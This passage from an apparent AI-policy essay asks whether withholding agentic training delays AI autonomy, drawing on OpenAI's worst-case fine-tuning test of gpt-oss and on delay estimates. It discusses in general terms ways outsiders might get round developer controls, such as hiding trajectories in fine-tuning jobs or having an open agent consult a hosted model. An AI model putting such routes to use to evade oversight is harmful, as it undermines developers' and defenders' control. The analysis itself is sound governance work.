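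People have a motive to turn most good models into agents, and outsiders have often published a first agent within about two months. They have little reason to convert a model of ordinary ability that lacks agentic training while they can buy or download good agents elsewhere. But if such a model reasons better than any available agent, it is a much more attractive target, and it is also the one whose autonomy a developer would most want to prevent. If even one group succeeds and publishes the weights, everyone else can use the agent.

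### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a determined outsider could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used OpenAI's own RL methods and assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing.

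The fine-tuned model still performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. Fine-tuning raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. Its cybersecurity scores barely changed, and it couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level in either area. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

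OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive agentic training, so this was not a test of withholding it. The small gain in cybersecurity therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning adds little to a model without such training.

Most of the reasons the model failed had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, made errors with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Expert trainers with a large budget didn't fix these general weaknesses by training on one kind of task, which gives some support to the idea that long-task skills are hard to add late. But the training set had only 264 challenges, and Wallace and colleagues warn that more varied data might have produced a better agent.

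The findings are also old. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level if progress continued. Researchers have proposed ways to make weights resist later training, but Wallace and colleagues thought developers would probably still need to create such methods, among others.

### Four kinds of access

If the weights are open, the developer can't intervene after release. Anyone can train the model on public trajectories, share improvements and try again after a failure. Withholding agentic training therefore delays autonomy only until the first competent team adds that training, though the model may remain weak on long tasks for longer.

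A **hosted model with a fine-tuning service** gives the developer more control. Customers send training examples and get private access to a modified model, but the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer can inspect the data, close an account, or test the modified model on agent tasks before the customer can use it.

A developer that sells fine-tuning will find it hard to withhold agentic training, because many customers want fine-tuning so that a model will use their own tools. If the developer allows this, it is selling the training it meant to withhold. It could refuse data with tool calls, but a few thousand trajectories would be easy to miss among ordinary training jobs, and tool calls can be hard to distinguish from structured answers. Testing the fine-tuned model is likely to work better than filtering the data, because it measures the ability that the developer is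 worried about.

Withholding agentic training suppresses autonomy most effectively when the model is hosted and users can't fine-tune it. They can still write a scaffold around it, as Bengio and colleagues conceded, but the scaffold has to rely on the agent skills the model already has. Training on Together AI's demonstrations more than doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified. If a hosted model would respond similarly to such training, withholding it would leave users with less than half the performance the model could have had.

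Users could get some of the rest with better engineering, such as the ordinary code that Dettmers used to correct a small model's tool calls. They could also have an open-weight agent operate the tools and consult the hosted model, the stronger reasoner, on hard decisions. The hosted model's developer would see only a series of questions. This might work well for jobs with a few difficult decisions, but badly when nearly every step needs good judgement.

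**Stolen weights** are technically the same as open ones, but a thief capable of stealing a frontier model probably has money and skilled staff, so the cost of conversion would hardly matter. The thief would also work in secret, and defenders might not know that they had only weeks or months to prepare. But the thief couldn't openly draw on other people's work with the same model. Withholding agentic training still has some value, because a thief could use a fully trained agent the same day.

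### One developer or all of them

If one developer withholds agentic training, customers who want an agent can buy one from a competitor. The developer loses sales, and the world has about as many agents as before. But the developer has a reasoner it can study with less worry about what the model might do.

If every frontier developer withheld agentic training, the best new agents would come from outsiders with smaller budgets and increasingly outdated teacher models. Withholding would then be much more likely to suppress autonomy on long tasks, at least until an outsider could afford RL at a frontier developer's scale.

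Such an agreement would be fragile. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of keeping to it for a year, the chance that all ten would do so is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The real chance could be lower, since one defection would give the others a reason to follow. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can solve this kind of problem. They hope non-agentic AI would make coordination easier, because countries could have many of AI's benefits without the most dangerous systems.

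When conversion takes little compute, an agreement is harder to enforce as well as easier to evade. Inspectors might notice a pretraining run that fills a data centre for months, but they would have much more trouble noticing 40 GPU-days of fine-tuning, about what Shen and colleagues used, inside a company that already runs thousands of processors. In his interview with 80000_Hours, Bengio calls for more research on ways to verify compliance between countries that distrust each other, and detecting such small runs looks like one of the harder cases.

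### How long the delay lasts

A simple estimate adds up the time an outsider needs:

$$T = T_{\text{data}} + T_{\text{training}} + T_{\text{debugging}}$$

The next table gives two illustrative scenarios. In the short one, a team already has trajectories and a recipe that suits the model. In the long one, the team has to build new tasks, add a missing training stage and solve problems nobody has encountered before.

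| Step | Short scenario | Long scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering data | 1 week | 3 months |
| Training | 1 week | 2 months |
| Debugging | 2 weeks | 4 months |
| Total | 4 weeks | 9 months |

These are guesses, but their range covers the two to six months that outsiders have taken with open models. A team that prepares its data before the release could skip most of the first step. The delay would also tend to shrink with each new model, as long as the old methods kept working.

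Whether that is long enough depends on what defenders have to do. The times below are also rough assumptions, and the last two columns show how much of each job defenders would finish if they worked at a steady pace.

| Defensive work | Time needed | Done in 4 weeks | Done in 9 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installing urgent software patches across an organisation | 1 month | 92% | 100% |
| Building and testing a new monitoring system | 6 months | 15% | 100% |
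| Passing a law and starting to enforce it | 2 years | 4% | 38% |

A law doesn't protect anyone until it is finished, so the 38% helps little unless something else covers the remaining 15 months. The delay is most useful for work that defenders can begin immediately. During that time, they can use the strong reasoning model, even without agentic training, and it could help them find and fix flaws in important software before anyone has an agent that can exploit those flaws.

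### Whether a few months matter

**The case that they do** rests partly on how fast agents improve. If every new model comes out without agentic training, outsiders' agents stay behind by $T$ each time, so the delay becomes a standing lag. With the length of the best agents' tasks doubling about every 3.6 months, a lag of $T$ months makes the available agents' tasks shorter by a factor of

$$2^{T/3.6}$$

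The factor is only about 1.2 for a lag of four weeks, but about 5.7 for nine months, the difference between a task that takes a person a working week and one that takes a day. This calculation assumes that all leading developers withhold agentic training and that progress continues at the same rate. The second assumption is doubtful if nobody is training frontier agents.

One argument against the value of a delay is that it helps only if somebody uses it well. Companies could use the time to make the reasoner stronger, and attackers could use it to prepare their data. Governments might feel less urgency because the dangerous version doesn't exist yet.

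Withholding agentic training could even make the eventual agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* describes non-agentic models that plan well as an "accelerant" for later agents. An overhang is ability that builds up unused and then becomes available all at once. The post raises the possibility of speeding up research on agents and slowing work on non-agentic planners, so that influential agents arrive while their planning is still weak.

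The overhang objection and the delay argument are in tension. If outsiders can convert each new model into an agent within weeks, little unused ability builds up, and the public sees agents improve in small steps. A large overhang requires withholding to work for years and then fail. An open-weight model that people can convert quickly is therefore unlikely to cause a sudden jump, but it gives defenders little time. A worldwide agreement to withhold agentic training could give them much more time, but the jump would be bigger if the agreement broke down.

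Developers could reduce that danger by converting their own models into agents under tight security and measuring the result, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would then know roughly what outsiders could build and could warn defenders before publishing the weights. However, they would have to create the agents they had decided not to release and keep them from being stolen.
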